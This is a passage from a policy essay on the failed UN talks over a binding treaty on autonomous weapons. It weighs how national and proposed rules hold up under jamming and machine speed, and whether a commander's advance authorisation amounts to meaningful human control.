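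The conference did not agree to a proposal by Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama to start negotiating a binding treaty. The UN Secretary-General, António Guterres, had wanted one by the end of 2026. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* relays a Reuters report that about 100 countries supported binding rules within a fairly short time, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the approach.

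Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey also preferred a non-binding agreement, according to RBC-Ukraine, citing the *Guardian*. Diplomats told the newspaper that Russia had deliberately dragged out the talks, while the American delegation had looked for wording everyone could accept. But the United States had also proposed taking five years to agree a mandate. Some delegates argued that existing law was enough.

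China, Iran and Ukraine were among the countries that supported a new protocol or were open to one. Their positions do not show what they would accept in practice. A government can risk little by supporting a treaty that it expects another country to block. Ukraine is also testing autonomous drones while fighting a country that is testing them too.

The countries that want binding rules could write their own treaty outside the convention, as others did for anti-personnel mines in 1997. They have enough support to do so. Anews reports the International Committee of the Red Cross as saying that 163 states in a UN General Assembly committee backed a call for negotiations in October. But if the United States and Russia stayed out, the treaty would not bind them, and they are two of the countries most likely to use these weapons on a large scale. The treaty might still influence them, for example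 if their allies refused to host weapons that broke it.

### How the rules hold up under attack

The table shows how each rule applies when a link is jammed and when an enemy acts faster than a person can. The British entry refers to the requirement now under review, and the UN entry refers to the requirement that negotiators deleted in September.

| Rule | Enemy jams the link | Enemy is too fast for a person |
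|---|---|---|
| US directive: an operator selects the target | The weapon may finish the attack but not select a new target | The selection may come too late |
| US directive: supervised defence | A ship's crew keeps control, but a distant launcher may lose its supervisor | The weapon fires, and the supervisor can stop only later shots |
| US directive: other approved autonomous weapons | The weapon continues within its limits or stops | Approval causes no delay |
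| Senate committee's draft | Nobody can intervene or take manual control | Intervention may come too late |
| British rule: people choose targets | The weapon can attack only what someone has already chosen | The choice may come too late |
| Deleted UN rule: people review AI-selected targets | The weapon must hold fire if nobody has reviewed the target | The weapon must wait for a review |

The deleted UN rule would have given the clearest protection against a machine's mistake. Read literally, and without an exception, it would also have stopped a ship from defending itself automatically if AI selected the targets. The United States therefore had a practical reason to object, though it could have asked for an exception like the one in its own directive.

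The rules that work best under jamming and at machine speed let a person decide in advance and the machine act later. If that advance decision does not count as human control, armed forces will have to give up either human control or several defences they already rely on.

### Does advance authorisation count as human control?

Campaigners want "meaningful human control", a phrase with no agreed definition. In a strict reading, a person must understand and approve each attack. In a looser reading, a person need only understand the weapon and the situation well enough to foresee what the weapon will attack. The Red Cross wants to ban autonomous weapons that are unpredictable or directly target people, and to restrict the rest, according to Anews. This would not ban every weapon that fires without a person approving each attack.

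The opposing case is that a commander controls a weapon by limiting where, when and at what it may fire. Commanders have always controlled some weapons this way. An artillery officer who orders ten minutes of fire on a hill does not approve each death, and cannot recall a shell in flight. An autonomous weapon that attacks only tanks might do less harm than shells that hit everything in the area. The American government similarly claimed in a 2018 paper, cited by the Congressional Research Service, that automatic identification can make strikes more accurate and reduce the risk to civilians.

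The comparison with artillery shows that a commander can control a weapon without approving each target. But an artillery officer knows roughly where the shells will land and can ask what is there. Someone who sends a drone to search 314 km² for tanks has to know what might look like a tank anywhere in that area. Limits on place, time and target type therefore provide human control only if they let the commander predict what the weapon will attack, so the Red Cross is right to make predictability a condition.

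The law of war requires commanders to weigh expected civilian harm against military advantage, and they can't do this from the target type alone, even a narrow one. The Israeli Harpy, which Just Security traces back to the early 1990s, finds and attacks radar transmitters without an operator. Its target type is fairly narrow because few civilian objects resemble a military radar. But if the enemy sets up a radar beside a hospital, the Harpy may attack the radar as intended and still kill patients.

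Their assessment also becomes less reliable with time. Suppose a commander checks a road, finds no civilian vehicles, and authorises a drone to attack military trucks there. Civilian vehicles arrive at random, on average once every four hours. The chance that at least one arrives while the authorisation lasts is:

> chance = 1 − e^(−average arrivals per hour × hours)

| Authorisation lasts | One road | Four such roads |
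|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 4% | 15% |
| 1 hour | 22% | 63% |
| 6 hours | 78% | 99.8% |

These are the chances that a civilian vehicle appears. Whether the drone attacks it depends on how well the software tells vehicles apart. The commander's check will probably still be accurate at the time of the attack if the drone is limited to ten minutes and one road, but it is almost certain to be out of date if the limits are six hours and four roads. In that case, the commander is relying entirely on the software to spare civilians.

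A working link would let someone call off the attack when the first civilian vehicle appeared. The law of war requires people to cancel an attack if it becomes clear that the target is not military, but if the link is jammed, they may not learn this in time. Supporters of advance authorisation should therefore accept much tighter limits for a weapon that may lose its link than for one that keeps it.

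An enemy can attack the limits too. False navigation signals can keep a drone operating after it has left its permitted area, and decoys can imitate the targets it is permitted to attack. A time limit is harder to defeat because the drone needs only its own clock to enforce it. It also partly limits the area. In still air, a drone that flies at 25 metres per second and must stop after ten minutes cannot get more than 15 km from its launch point, even if its navigation system is wrong about its position.

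The argument for a ban on targeting people is partly moral. In its statement in WFTV, the Red Cross says that humans should never hand life-and-death decisions to machines. A defender of advance authorisation can reply that the commander made the decision and the machine carried it out. This reply is convincing if the commander knew who was there, but not if the machine worked out from a person's shape or movements that they were an enemy. The moral argument also has a difficulty, because tanks and aircraft usually have people inside, and a ban on weapons that directly target people would still let machines kill them.

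A more practical reason to treat people differently is that a soldier can surrender or be wounded after the commander authorises the attack, and it then becomes unlawful to attack them. The software would have to recognise a raised hand or an injury, perhaps in smoke or at night. This problem does not arise for automatic ship defences against incoming missiles. Tank crews can surrender, but they often have to leave the tank to do it, and a weapon that attacks only vehicles may then not target them.

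The argument from speed is also weakest for attacks on people. A soldier walking at 1.5 metres per second needs more than five minutes to cross 500 metres, which gives an operator with a working link time for 33 ten-second decisions. Jamming would still protect that soldier from a drone that needs an operator's approval to attack, so an army that accepted the Red Cross's proposed ban would be unable to complete some attacks. The American directive treats people and objects differently to some extent, since its exemption for supervised defences applies only when they target objects. But it allows weapons that target people if senior officials approve them, whereas the Red Cross would ban them even with that approval.
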